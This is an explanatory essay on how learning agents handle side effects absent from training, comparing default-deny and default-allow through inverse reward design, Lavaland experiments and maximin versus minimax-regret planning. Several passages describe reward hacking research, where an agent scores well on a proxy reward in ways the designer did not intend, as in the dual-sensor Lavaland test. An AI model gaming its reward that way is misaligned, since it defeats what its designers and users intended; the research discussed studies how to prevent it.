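# Default-deny and default-allow: how agents should treat side effects their training never covered

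## Effects that the training data says nothing about

Suppose a household robot that carries laundry between rooms has learned from its owner's corrections not to knock over vases. A child then stands a row of dominoes across the hall floor. The robot has never encountered anything like this, and it has to go through the row or around it.

A *side effect* is a change an agent makes to its environment that is not part of its task. People can teach an agent which side effects to avoid by answering its questions, correcting it or showing it how to do the task, but this teaching covers only the effects that came up. A change to a feature or object that never occurred during the teaching is a *novel effect*, and the agent needs some rule for it. Under *default-deny*, the agent treats a novel effect as forbidden, or as costly as the evidence permits, until a human answer, a demonstration or a proof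 *clears* it, which means moving it from unknown to permitted. Under *default-allow*, a novel effect carries no penalty until there is evidence against it. A *graded default* sets the penalty in proportion to some property of the effect, such as how hard it is to undo.

A stock example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot knocks over a vase because it is in the way of the job. Later papers define "side effect" slightly differently. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) counts any change that the goal did not explicitly prescribe, good or bad. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) covers only undesirable ones, such as the dirt a robot leaves on a rug when its designers forgot to include the rug in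 its model. The wider definition suits novel effects better, because nobody has yet told the agent whether they are undesirable.

### A weight that made no difference in training

Most work on the problem uses a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of choice over time. A *state* describes the world at one moment, such as where the robot stands and which vases are whole. In each state the agent takes an action, and the probabilities of the next states depend only on the present state and that action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards.

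Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use a linear reward. A *feature* φ is a measured property, and its *weight* w is how much each unit of it adds to or subtracts from the reward:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

A *learned penalty* is a reward deduction for side effects, or a constraint on them, that the agent infers from human answers, feedback, demonstrations or a reward written by a designer. If the penalty is linear, learning it means learning its weights.

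Suppose the laundry robot loses one point for every second it takes. Its penalty has two features, vases broken (weight *v*) and domino rows toppled (weight *d*):

reward = −seconds + *v* × (vases broken) + *d* × (rows toppled)

In training, the direct route takes 6 seconds and breaks a vase, while the detour takes 10 seconds. The direct route scores −6 + *v* and the detour −10, so an owner who insists on the detour has shown that *v* is below −4. Longer and shorter detours in other rooms would narrow *v* further, but they wouldn't help determine *d*, because *d* is multiplied by zero on every training route. Changing *d* from 0 to −100 or +5 would not change any training route's score.

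When the dominoes are in the hall, going through still takes 6 seconds and going around takes 10. Going through scores −6 + *d*, and going around scores −10. The robot goes through if *d* is above −4 and around if it is below, so its choice depends entirely on *d*, which training did not determine.

More data of the same kind will not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that several reward functions often fit a data source even in the limit of infinite data. If two of them produce exactly the same expert behaviour, they cannot be told apart from any number of demonstrations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalises this by treating a data source as a function from rewards to data and grouping rewards that yield the same data. In the laundry example, every value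 of *d* falls in the same group.

Probabilistic reasoning does not solve the problem either. For any given *v*, the training evidence is equally likely under *d* = 0 and *d* = −100, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their method on this principle, treating two reward functions as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in the training environment, whichever one the designer wrote.

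Data about vases and bottle tops cannot settle how a robot should treat dominoes, even if the robot generalises sensibly. Dominoes stand upright and fall over easily, as vases do, so perhaps the robot should extend the penalty to them. Amodei and colleagues suggest training a general penalty over many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A penalty trained that way would certainly cover more effects. But dominoes are also small and hard, like the bottle tops that the owner is glad to have cleared off the floor. Whoever builds the learner decides, knowingly or not, which resemblance matters, and that decision then works as a default.

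The unknown weight on the dominoes doesn't matter if the hall is wide and the direct route misses them, because the same route is then best under every reward that fits the training data. The weight starts to matter when the direct route to the task would cause the novel effect.

### Defaults that nobody chose

An agent whose designers never thought about novel effects still has a default. It is often default-allow, because leaving a feature out of the reward amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective covering a single aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". An agent that optimises such an objective may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. With *d* = 0, for example, the robot flattens the dominoes to save four seconds. A designer can penalise breaking vases in advance,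 but the agent could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting electrical sockets or damaging walls, and listing them all may not be feasible.

Another unplanned default is whatever number the learning method produces outside its training data. Saisubramanian and colleagues extend their penalty to unseen situations with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. In their box-pushing test, the penalty is 10 for pushing the box over surface type 1 and 5 for surface type 2. If the robot later met a new surface with the code 3, it would get a penalty near 5 only because of how the surfaces were numbered. Trees split numbers at thresholds, so 3 would fall on the same side as 2. *Inverse Reward Design* describes a more dangerous case, in which a robot's terrain classifier gives a meaningless reading for lava.

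Neural networks may respond to unfamiliar inputs in a fairly predictable way. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets. As inputs grew less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards one constant, close to the best single answer a network could give without seeing the input. The researchers attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the terms that don't depend on the input dominate the output.

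For a penalty model that minimises squared error, that constant is the average penalty in the training set. If 5 examples in 100 carried a penalty of 20 and the rest none, the average would be 1, which is less than the four seconds at stake, so the robot would go through the dominoes. If half the examples had carried that penalty, the average would be 10 and the robot would go around. Its treatment of dominoes would then depend on whatever mix of examples had been collected. Extending the finding from image classifiers to penalty models is a guess, and Kang and colleagues report exceptions, including adversarial inputs. They also show that a designer can use the drift. They trained classifiers to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, any fixed guess averages −3.5, so a network that has drifted all the way to its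 constant abstains.

An engineer can also produce default-deny without intending to, by choosing a planner that guards against the worst reward still compatible with the feedback. Such a planner assumes that *d* is the lowest value the engineer allowed. If that value is −100, the robot would spend up to 106 seconds going around the row, and at −1,000 it could spend more than a quarter of an hour.

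Worst-case planning is rare in practice. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback and then plan as if it were the true one. They add that the papers proposing these methods include no estimate of the loss this may cause, so a user cannot tell whether the result is safe to deploy.

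### What counts as new

Whether an effect is novel depends on how the agent describes the world. If the robot's features record small hard objects on the floor, the dominoes are familiar, because it has encountered hundreds of such objects. They are novel if the features instead record arrangements that somebody made on purpose, since the robot has never encountered one.

A coarse description can leave out the details that make a situation new. The penalty model in the box-pushing test uses only two features, whether the agent is pushing the box and what type of surface it is on. A cat asleep on the rug would change neither, so the robot would apply what it had learned about bare rugs. With a very fine description, the same vase with a new chip in it becomes an unknown object, and the agent applies its default to decisions that training had already settled.

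The measured size of a change also depends on how the world is described. In the planning problems that Klassen and colleagues study, a state is a list of true propositions, and the planner can minimise the number it changes beyond those the goal requires. Knocking over a row of forty dominoes counts as one change if the state has a single proposition for the row ("the row is standing"), and as forty if it has one for each domino. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be represented as constant or as constantly changing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced small test environments for safety problems, notes a similar sensitivity in measures that compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

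Default-deny protects only against effects that the agent can represent. Klassen and colleagues remark that people typically design planning domains by hand for specific tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects. An agent with no symbol for dominoes could knock over a row of them while obeying a strict rule against unapproved changes, because its description of the world would not change.

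### Two errors and their costs

A default can permit a harmful effect, which may be impossible to undo, or forbid a harmless one. Forbidding a harmless effect may delay the agent by a few seconds while it finds another way through the hall, or prevent it from finishing the task if there is no other way. If the agent stops to ask, it also takes up somebody's attention, and an agent that forbids everything unfamiliar may be unable to do anything.

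Designers of secure computer systems faced the same choice half a century ago, when they had to decide who could read or change which files. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among their design principles and credited the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. One reason they give is that the designers of any large system will have given some objects too little thought, and refusing access to those is safer. Another is that a faulty rule for granting access tends to shut out a legitimate user, which people notice quickly, whereas a faulty rule for excluding people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

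Much of the argument carries over to side effects. An owner will soon notice a robot that halts in front of the dominoes, but may not notice for months that a robot is throwing away unfamiliar scraps of paper. The parallel is weaker when caution causes little inconvenience. A user locked out of a file complains, but an owner has little reason to complain about a robot that takes a slightly longer route every day, so needless caution can go unnoticed too.

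Massacci raises a more basic objection in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*. The 1975 principle rests on the assumption that a system's purpose is to use information. If such a system refuses a user, she keeps the access she already had and is no worse off. But refusal is safe only where leaving things alone is safe, and that isn't guaranteed when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack on a heating system's internet connection made the heaters reboot in an endless loop that eventually shut the heating down. Residents got it back only after somebody disconnected the system by hand. Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had refused manual access. Similarly, a household agent that refuses to disturb a row of dominoes may leave a tap running on the other side.

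If the robot knew how likely the dominoes were to matter, it could weigh the two errors directly. Suppose toppling them loses 100 points if somebody cares about them and nothing otherwise. The detour takes 4 extra seconds and so loses 4 points, which means going through is worth it only if the chance that somebody cares is below 4 per cent. Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects should be expected to be negative on average, because they disrupt a status quo that may already reflect what people want. This is a general reason to set such chances high, but an average over all side effects is little help in estimating the chance for this row of dominoes. The training data provides neither that probability nor the weight the robot should give the dominoes.

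Some decision rules don't need the probability. *Maximin* chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. *Minimax regret* chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli's proposal, applied to planning, is minimax regret. They use it because they know only which rewards fit the feedback, not how probable each one is.

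## Lavaland and worst-case planning over uncertain rewards

Maximin needs a set of possible rewards from which to take the worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build that set from the reward a designer has written, which they call a *proxy reward* because it stands in for the one the designer intended. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the proxy as evidence about the intended reward.

In the Lavaland example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot called Rob to drive to a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and dirt paths, and checks that Rob behaves well on a map with those two terrains. Rob then goes to work somewhere with lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that took the reward literally would drive straight through it.

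The paper likens Rob's problem to a listener's. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Rob can likewise consider what Alice would have written if she had wanted something else. If she had minded grass less, she would have noticed Rob making needless detours on the training map and changed the reward. If she had hated lava, Rob would have behaved the same on the training map, so she would have had no reason to change the reward. Rob can therefore put some trust in her number for grass but none in her number for lava.

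### Inferring the intended weights

Let *p* be the proxy and *w* a list of weights that Alice might have intended. If Rob optimised *p* on the training map, it would spend some average number of steps on each terrain. Call that list of counts F(*p*). Multiplying each count by its weight in *w* and adding up the results gives *w*·F(*p*), which is what Rob's behaviour would be worth to a designer who really wanted *w*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to valuable behaviour on the training map:

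P(*p* | *w*) = exp(β *w*·F(*p*)) / Z(*w*)

β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. Suppose Alice is choosing between two proxies, and one produces behaviour worth 1 point more to her. The odds that she writes the better one are e^β to 1, which is even at β = 0, about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 150 to 1 at β = 5.

Bayes' rule turns the model round. Before Rob takes the proxy into account, it has a *prior*, which is a probability P(*w*) for each candidate. Afterwards it has a *posterior*:

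P(*w* | *p*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·F(*p*)) / Z(*w*)

Z(*w*) is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities of all the proxies Alice could have written add up to 1. Rob can't leave it out, because it differs between candidates. Suppose every route on the training map ends at the target. A candidate that gave the target 1,000 points would give every route a high score, and without Z(*w*) the posterior would favour that candidate for this reason alone. Z(*w*) grows by the same factor and cancels the advantage.

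To compute Z(*w*) exactly, Rob would have to add up exp(β *w*·F(*q*)) for every reward *q* that Alice could have written. There may be infinitely many, and finding F(*q*) for just one of them means solving a planning problem. The researchers tried two approximations:

- **Sampling rewards.** Rob draws a limited number of rewards at random, plans for each of them on the training map and adds up only those. Including the candidate *w* itself in the sum helped.
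- **Adding up over routes.** Rob adds up over the routes through the training map instead of over rewards. This borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. Rob works out how it would behave under the proxy and then proceeds as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times, so a higher β amounts to more evidence.

The lava weight drops out of this formula, as the domino weight did in the laundry example. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is the same as its prior. The choice of prior therefore determines how bad the worst case for lava can be.

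### Planning for the worst sample

Suppose Rob now draws four weight lists from the posterior that differ only in the weight on lava: −10, −1, 0 and +5. The short route to the target has four steps, one of them on lava, while the detour has eight steps and no lava. Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward.

| Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| −1 | −5 | −8 |
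| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +5 | +1 | −8 |
| Mean of the four (−1.5) | −5.5 | −8 |

If Rob plans with the mean, it drives over the lava. If it plans for the worst case, it compares −14 for the short route with −8 for the detour and takes the detour, although three of the four samples favour the short route.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) adapts the same observation model to several proxies, each written for a different training environment, and then maximises expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected maximising expected reward because planning with an average over rewards is the same as planning with one fixed reward, so the robot would ignore the uncertainty it had computed.

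Under worst-case planning, drawing more samples makes the robot more cautious even though it has learned nothing more about lava. If the prior spreads the lava weight evenly between −10 and +10, the lowest of four samples is −6 on average, and the lowest of a hundred is about −9.8.

There are two ways to apply the worst case. Under the *whole-route rule*, Rob scores each route ξ by the single sample that is worst for the route as a whole:

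choose the ξ that maximises min over *w* of *w*·φ(ξ)

Under the *per-step rule*, Rob looks for the worst sample separately at every step and adds up the results:

choose the ξ that maximises the sum over steps *t* of (min over *w* of *w*·φ(*s*ₜ))

When lava is the only unknown, the two rules agree because the same sample is worst at every lava step. With several unknowns, they can disagree. Suppose the map also has ice, which is new to Rob too. One sample gives lava −10 and ice +3, and another gives lava +2 and ice −8. A four-step route crosses one square of each. Under the whole-route rule, the terrain totals −7 in the first sample and −6 in the second, so the route scores −11 after subtracting 4 for the steps. Under the per-step rule, Rob uses −10 for lava from the first sample and −8 for ice from the second, so the route scores −22 after the same subtraction. If the detour scores −15,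 Rob crosses under the whole-route rule but takes the detour under the per-step rule.

The per-step rule is always at least as cautious as the whole-route rule, because it can use the same sample at every step. In a trial before the main experiment, the researchers found it substantially more robust, and they suspect this is because the number of samples is limited. For example, suppose three unfamiliar terrains each independently get a bad weight in one sample out of ten. With a hundred samples, Rob will almost certainly have at least one bad weight for each terrain, which is enough for the per-step rule. The whole-route rule needs a single sample that is bad for all three, and the chance of having one is only about 10 per cent.

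If that explanation is right, the per-step rule did better partly because it made up for crude sampling. It also guards against combinations that the posterior may not contain. In the ice example, neither sample treats both terrains as dangerous. But the per-step rule is easier to compute because it gives every state a fixed score that an ordinary planner can use. Under the whole-route rule, a route's score may not break down into scores for its states, so the planner needs a different technique, such as linear programming.

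### The reference point

Worst-case planning also depends on where zero falls on each reward's scale. Suppose Rob can go left or right and has two sampled rewards, A and B. Going left scores 10 under A and 3 under B. Going right scores 2 under A and 4 under B. The worst case is 3 for left and 2 for right, so Rob goes left.

Now suppose an engineer shifts the feature values so that going right scores zero under both rewards. This takes 2 off both actions under A and 4 off both actions under B. Left now scores 8 under A and −1 under B. Its worst case is −1, which is lower than right's 0, so Rob goes right. The gap between the two actions is the same as before under each reward, and a robot that planned with the average reward would still go left.

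An action placed at zero thus becomes the robot's fallback. Rob will leave it only for something that is better under every sampled reward. Since the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the designer should choose the reference point on purpose, and they compared three:

- **The initial state.** Every sampled reward gives the starting state a score of zero. When the samples disagree strongly about everything else, Rob stays where it is, or tries to. The paper counts this as an advantage, although Massacci's objection to denying access applies here too.
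- **The training feature counts.** The average features that Rob would have produced on the training map score zero. When in doubt, Rob tries to match what it would have done there.
- **The other available routes.** For each sampled reward, Rob subtracts the logarithm of a sum over all routes, in which better routes count for more. A route then does well if it compares well with the alternatives under every sample, which brings the rule close to minimax regret.

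The training feature counts worked best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. Even with lava on the map, Rob could usually find a route much like those it had taken in training. The researchers expect the right choice to vary with the situation. If a robot's surroundings had changed completely, it would find no route like those from training, so matching the old feature counts would give it little guidance.

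### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a small grid world where Rob moves one square at a time in any of four directions. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map was 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They compared the share of runs that touched lava for robots that used inverse reward design and for a robot that took the proxy literally.

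In the simplest version, Rob had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. Another version tested for reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the written reward in a way the designer did not want. Rob had two sensors, and in training both identified every terrain correctly. At test time, one sensor identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. Because the sensors had always agreed in training, Rob could not tell which one Alice's reward should rely on. A cautious robot therefore heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

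A more realistic version removed the lava feature. Each square now gave Rob 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the hidden terrain type. Alice's intended reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers used linear regression to fit a reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of these terrains. Many weightings of the 50 numbers score the familiar terrains almost identically but give lava different scores, because its numbers follow a different pattern. Rob can therefore be uncertain about lava squares without having any concept of lava. In the other condition, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and Alice's reward applied to the labels.

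The paper shows its results as bar charts and does not state the shares in the text. Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot in both simple versions, and did about as well with the raw numbers. With the classifier, all the methods did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had to give every lava square one of three wrong labels, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it works from behaviour in terrain that the classifier has already labelled. The labels are not a linear function of the raw numbers, so the method had to find a linear reward that reproduced the behaviour while also estimating its uncertainty about that reward.

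The result with raw numbers is the most impressive, because nobody has to supply a feature for each danger. But it still relies on a linear reward, and the researchers say that if they had encoded terrain as colour values, probably no linear reward would have come close to what Alice wanted.

The measure also favours caution because it counts only the runs that touch lava, not the extra steps Rob took or whether it reached the target. A robot that never moved would therefore get a perfect score. The only new terrain was harmful, so the test could not distinguish a robot that was good at recognising danger from one that avoided everything unfamiliar.

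### The pot of gold

If the lava in the worked example were gold, Rob would still take the detour, because the training map had no gold either and the four sampled weights would be the same. If gold's true weight is +5, Rob ends up with −8 when it could have had +1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that risk-averse planning makes the robot avoid potentially good things, "like a giant pot of gold", as well as lava. They expect to remedy this with follow-up questions to the designer, chosen using the posterior.

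In the worked example, suppose the four weights are equally likely and Rob can ask its owner which is correct before it sets off. It then takes the detour if the weight is −10 and the short route otherwise, and scores −4 on average. Without asking, it scores −8 if it plans for the worst case and −5.5 on average if it plans with the mean. Asking therefore improves the average score by 4 points for a robot that plans for the worst case and by 1.5 for one that plans with the mean. The cautious robot has more to gain, provided that the question is less trouble for its owner than the four steps it saves.

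*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method by having Rob ask a person to compare candidate rewards according to the behaviour they produce in one training environment. If that environment has no lava, Rob cannot learn the lava weight from the answers, so the questions have to use a map that has lava.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) moves the questions to the environments the robot encounters in use. The robot collects these environments into a batch, then asks which of several candidate rewards performs best in each one. It updates its posterior with the answers and starts the next batch from the result. In the meantime, it plans cautiously.

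To test this on new features, Liampas kept some features at zero in the early batches and introduced them a few at a time. Each batch had five environments and two questions, and each question needed an answer for every environment. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. But a program that knew the true reward gave the answers, and Liampas expects a person to find the comparisons much harder.

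Liampas also tried two kinds of caution. One used the per-step worst case across 10 or 100 samples. The other took the average reward in each state and subtracted its variance across the samples, multiplied by 1 or 100. A multiplier of 1 worked best, balancing reward and certainty well. But while the robot was still unsure of the reward, its caution greatly reduced its performance. Under the two most cautious settings, it tended to stay near its starting square, which Liampas calls "blindness to success".

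A variance penalty can be harsher than worst-case planning. For the lava weights −10, −1, 0 and +5, the mean is −1.5 and the variance is 29.25, so subtracting the variance once gives the lava square a score of −30.75, about three times as bad as the worst sample. The penalty also applies to good surprises. If the samples for gold were 0 and +10, worst-case planning would score gold at 0, but the mean minus the variance would be 5 − 25 = −20. Liampas notes that an agent with a very high variance penalty might choose a harmful action whose reward it is sure of over the intended action, whose reward is uncertain.

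*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also starts from a reward that a person wrote. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains an agent on this proxy reward, collects a person's preferences between trajectories, uses them to correct the proxy, and repeats. People may find it easier to compare behaviour than to judge lists of weights. But the initial agent optimizes the proxy as written, so the method starts out closer to default-allow. If the proxy has no penalty for lava, the agent may drive through it in training before anyone can object.

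### Learning caution from demonstrations

Often a robot has no written reward and must learn from a person's demonstrations. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to ground robots in this situation. They also wanted training to produce a single set of weights, because planning against many rewards while driving takes a lot of computation.

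The method computes a posterior for each terrain's weight and measures how spread out it is, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (every value equally likely). If the spread reaches a threshold, the terrain gets the lowest weight allowed. Otherwise it gets the average weight under its posterior.

They tested this in a simulated village with asphalt, grass and mud. A person drove the robot around an area without mud and kept almost entirely to the asphalt. The reward weights could be −2, −1, 0 or 1. For comparison, they trained a standard method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, on the same demonstrations. It left mud at its starting weight of 0 and gave grass −0.304, so the unseen mud scored higher than grass.

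Ellis and colleagues ran their method with a uniform prior and with an informed prior that included some knowledge of the terrains. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

| | Standard method | Uniform prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: time in mud | 31.2% | 20.9% | 6.2% |
| Test 1: path length | 327.0 | 335.8 | 343.4 |
| Test 2: time in mud | 17.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Test 2: path length | 267.2 | 436.0 | 431.0 |
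| Test 3: time in mud | 89.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Test 3: path length | 465.0 | 454.6 | 492.6 |

Avoiding mud made the route over 60 per cent longer in test 2. In test 3, however, the robot with the uniform prior avoided the mud and took a slightly shorter route than the standard method produced.

However, these results are not really evidence for worst-case planning. The threshold was 0.99, but the spread for mud was only 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so mud got its average weight (−0.687 and −1.253) instead of the minimum of −2. Much of the improvement probably came from penalizing unseen terrain from the start. Under the uniform prior, its weight started at −0.5, the average of the four permitted weights, whereas the standard method started it at zero.

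Lowering the threshold would have caused a different problem. According to the paper, the model with the uniform prior would give −2 to both mud and grass at a threshold of 0.95. The driver had avoided grass, so the demonstrations contained little information about how bad it was. The robot would then have had no reason to prefer familiar grass to unseen mud.

### Combining two conflicting rewards

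*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers a robot with two conflicting rewards. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past behaviour suggests that she prefers cake. At least one of the rewards must be wrong, and multiplying their probabilities in the usual way can make every candidate reward look very unlikely.

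Multitask Inverse Reward Design simulates a set of trajectories, some from an agent optimising one of the two original rewards and the rest from an agent optimising the other, then infers a single reward that would explain the whole set. Repeating this with different proportions produces a distribution over rewards. The researchers prove that, in the training environment, every reward in the distribution leads to a blend of the two original behaviours. Following any of them there therefore earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two originals.

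They also describe a more cautious variant that takes each weight independently from either reward, which allows combinations found in neither. They compared the two methods in a simulated kitchen, where the robot can irreversibly turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then irreversibly into cake or toast. One reward gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The planner tries to avoid actions that would prevent it from satisfying a plausible reward later.

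With the original method, the robot makes dough. Both rewards lead to something made from dough, so it ignores the lost chance to make pasta. With the cautious variant, the robot leaves the flour alone because it allows for both high weights being mistaken, in which case Alice would want pasta.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider each of these outcomes correct under a different requirement. The robot should make dough if it should trust what the two rewards agree on, and save the flour if each weight may be wrong independently of the others. Which assumption is better depends on how the rewards went wrong, so no experiment in the kitchen could settle it.

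Their guarantee concerns behaviour in the training environment, so it does not extend to novel effects. They point out that a robot going somewhere new needs a distribution that includes the true reward itself, which a blend of training behaviours might not supply.

### Worst cases without a prior

Inverse reward design gets its worst case for lava from the prior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) do not use a prior in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They start from a *reference policy*, a known way of behaving, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* over the situations this policy visits. The agent then plans for the worst reward that satisfies this assumption.

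They show that this amounts to maximising the following score, up to a constant and a change of scale:

*r* × E − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − E²)

E is the agent's average proxy reward, scaled so that the reference policy's reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. χ² measures how much the agent and the reference policy differ in how often they visit each situation. When *r* is low, the proxy is a poor guide, so the agent gives it less weight and stays closer to the reference policy.

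The penalty for going somewhere is larger the more rarely the reference policy went there. Suppose the reference policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time on gravel and a new policy would spend 5 per cent. The square root of χ² is then about 1.6. If the reference policy had spent only 0.01 per cent of its time on gravel, the square root would be about 5, and if it had never touched gravel, χ² would be infinite. Liu and colleagues say that the worst-case reward in places the reference policy never visited can be arbitrarily bad, because no data constrains it, and their guarantee covers only policies that avoid those places. The default is therefore graded for rare situations and an absolute default-deny for new ones, which also rules out going to a new place for a pot of gold, however large.

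In five test environments, their agents had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that keeps an agent close to the reference policy while relying on a single proxy. This is expected, because their method optimises worst-case return, but their agents also had higher average rewards and less variation over a large range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward. A second version assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features, which lets it show which feature weights make up the worst case. A designer could then see, for example, that an agent was taking long detours because the weight on gravel was unknown.

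## Maximin and minimax regret for an unknown penalty

In Lavaland, the robot planned for its worst sampled reward, but an engineer could keep the same samples and use a different decision rule. A case with a single unknown number is the easiest way to work out whether this would change how the robot treats a novel effect.

Suppose delivering the laundry is worth 10 points. Plan A goes straight through the dominoes and receives an unknown penalty *w*, between 0 and a maximum *W*. Plan B goes around them and loses a known *d* points. Plan A is therefore worth 10 − *w* and plan B 10 − *d*.

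### How large the penalty must be

Under maximin, the robot compares each plan's worst-case value. Plan A could be worth as little as 10 − *W*, while plan B is worth 10 − *d* however much the dominoes matter. The robot therefore takes the detour if *W* exceeds *d*.

Under minimax regret, the agent compares how far each plan could fall short of the better one. If it goes through and the penalty is *W*, it gets 10 − *W* instead of 10 − *d*, a shortfall of *W* − *d*. If it goes around and the penalty would have been zero, the shortfall is *d*. So it takes the detour only when *W* − *d* exceeds *d*, that is, when *W* exceeds 2*d*.

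With a detour costing 4 points:

| | *W* = 6 | *W* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst value, through | 4 | −10 |
| Worst value, around | 6 | 6 |
| Largest regret, through | 2 | 16 |
| Largest regret, around | 4 | 4 |
| Maximin chooses | around | around |
| Minimax regret chooses | through | around |

When *W* is 6, the maximin robot takes the detour and loses 4 points for certain to avoid a penalty that could exceed that loss by at most 2 points.

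Sometimes there is no detour, and the only alternative to plan A is to do nothing, which is worth 0. Doing nothing gives up all 10 points, so the thresholds rise to 10 for maximin and 20 for minimax regret. At *W* = 15, the maximin robot leaves the laundry where it is and the minimax-regret robot delivers it. At *W* = 25, neither delivers it. Under both rules, a robot accepts more possible harm when avoiding it would mean giving up more of the task's value.

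Without an assumed ceiling on *W*, both rules forbid the side effect, however many points the robot loses by taking the detour. The robot's choice therefore depends heavily on the ceiling. Switching to minimax regret only halves the ceiling's effect. With a ceiling of 1,000, the robot accepts any detour that loses it fewer than 500 points, compared with 1,000 under maximin.

A robot can reduce its largest regret further by choosing at random. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, note that hedging between possibilities generally requires randomised policies. In the hall, the robot minimises its largest expected regret by going through with probability *d*/*W*. With *d* = 4 and *W* = 20, that is one trip in five, and its largest expected regret falls from 4 to 3.2. A maximin robot gains nothing by randomising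 here. An owner would probably be unhappy with a robot that knocks down the dominoes on one trip in five, especially if the damage can't be undone.

### When the effect might be good

The calculation so far assumes that toppling the dominoes can't be good, but the owner might want them off the floor. Let *G* be the largest benefit that going through could bring, so *w* can be anywhere from −*G* to *W*.

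This makes no difference to the maximin robot, which still considers only *W*. For the minimax-regret robot, taking the detour could now miss the benefit as well as waste time, so the detour's largest shortfall is *d* + *G*. The robot goes around only if *W* exceeds 2*d* + *G*.

In the earlier Lavaland example, the sampled weights for lava ran from −10 to +5 and the detour took four extra steps, so *W* = 10, *G* = 5 and *d* = 4. The largest regret would be *W* − *d* = 6 on the short route and *G* + *d* = 9 on the detour, so a robot minimising regret would drive over the lava.

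If the range is symmetric, so that *G* equals *W*, the condition for going around under minimax regret can never hold. If the robot may randomise, that rule makes it go through 60 per cent of the time when *d* = 4 and *W* = 20. An engineer who widens the range at both ends to be more careful gets default-deny under maximin and default-allow under minimax regret. Unlimited possible harm produces a veto under both rules only if the possible benefit is limited. Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects tend to be negative, which is a reason to make *W* larger than *G*, but their argument doesn't determine how much larger.

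### Between the average and the worst case

If the robot has a prior over *w*, it can instead maximise expected value, going around when the average penalty exceeds *d*. When every value from 0 to *W* is equally likely, the average is *W*/2, so the robot goes around when *W* exceeds 2*d*, as it does under minimax regret. With other priors, the two rules can disagree. If *d* = 4 and the penalty is 20 with 5 per cent probability and otherwise zero, only the robot that maximises expected value goes through.

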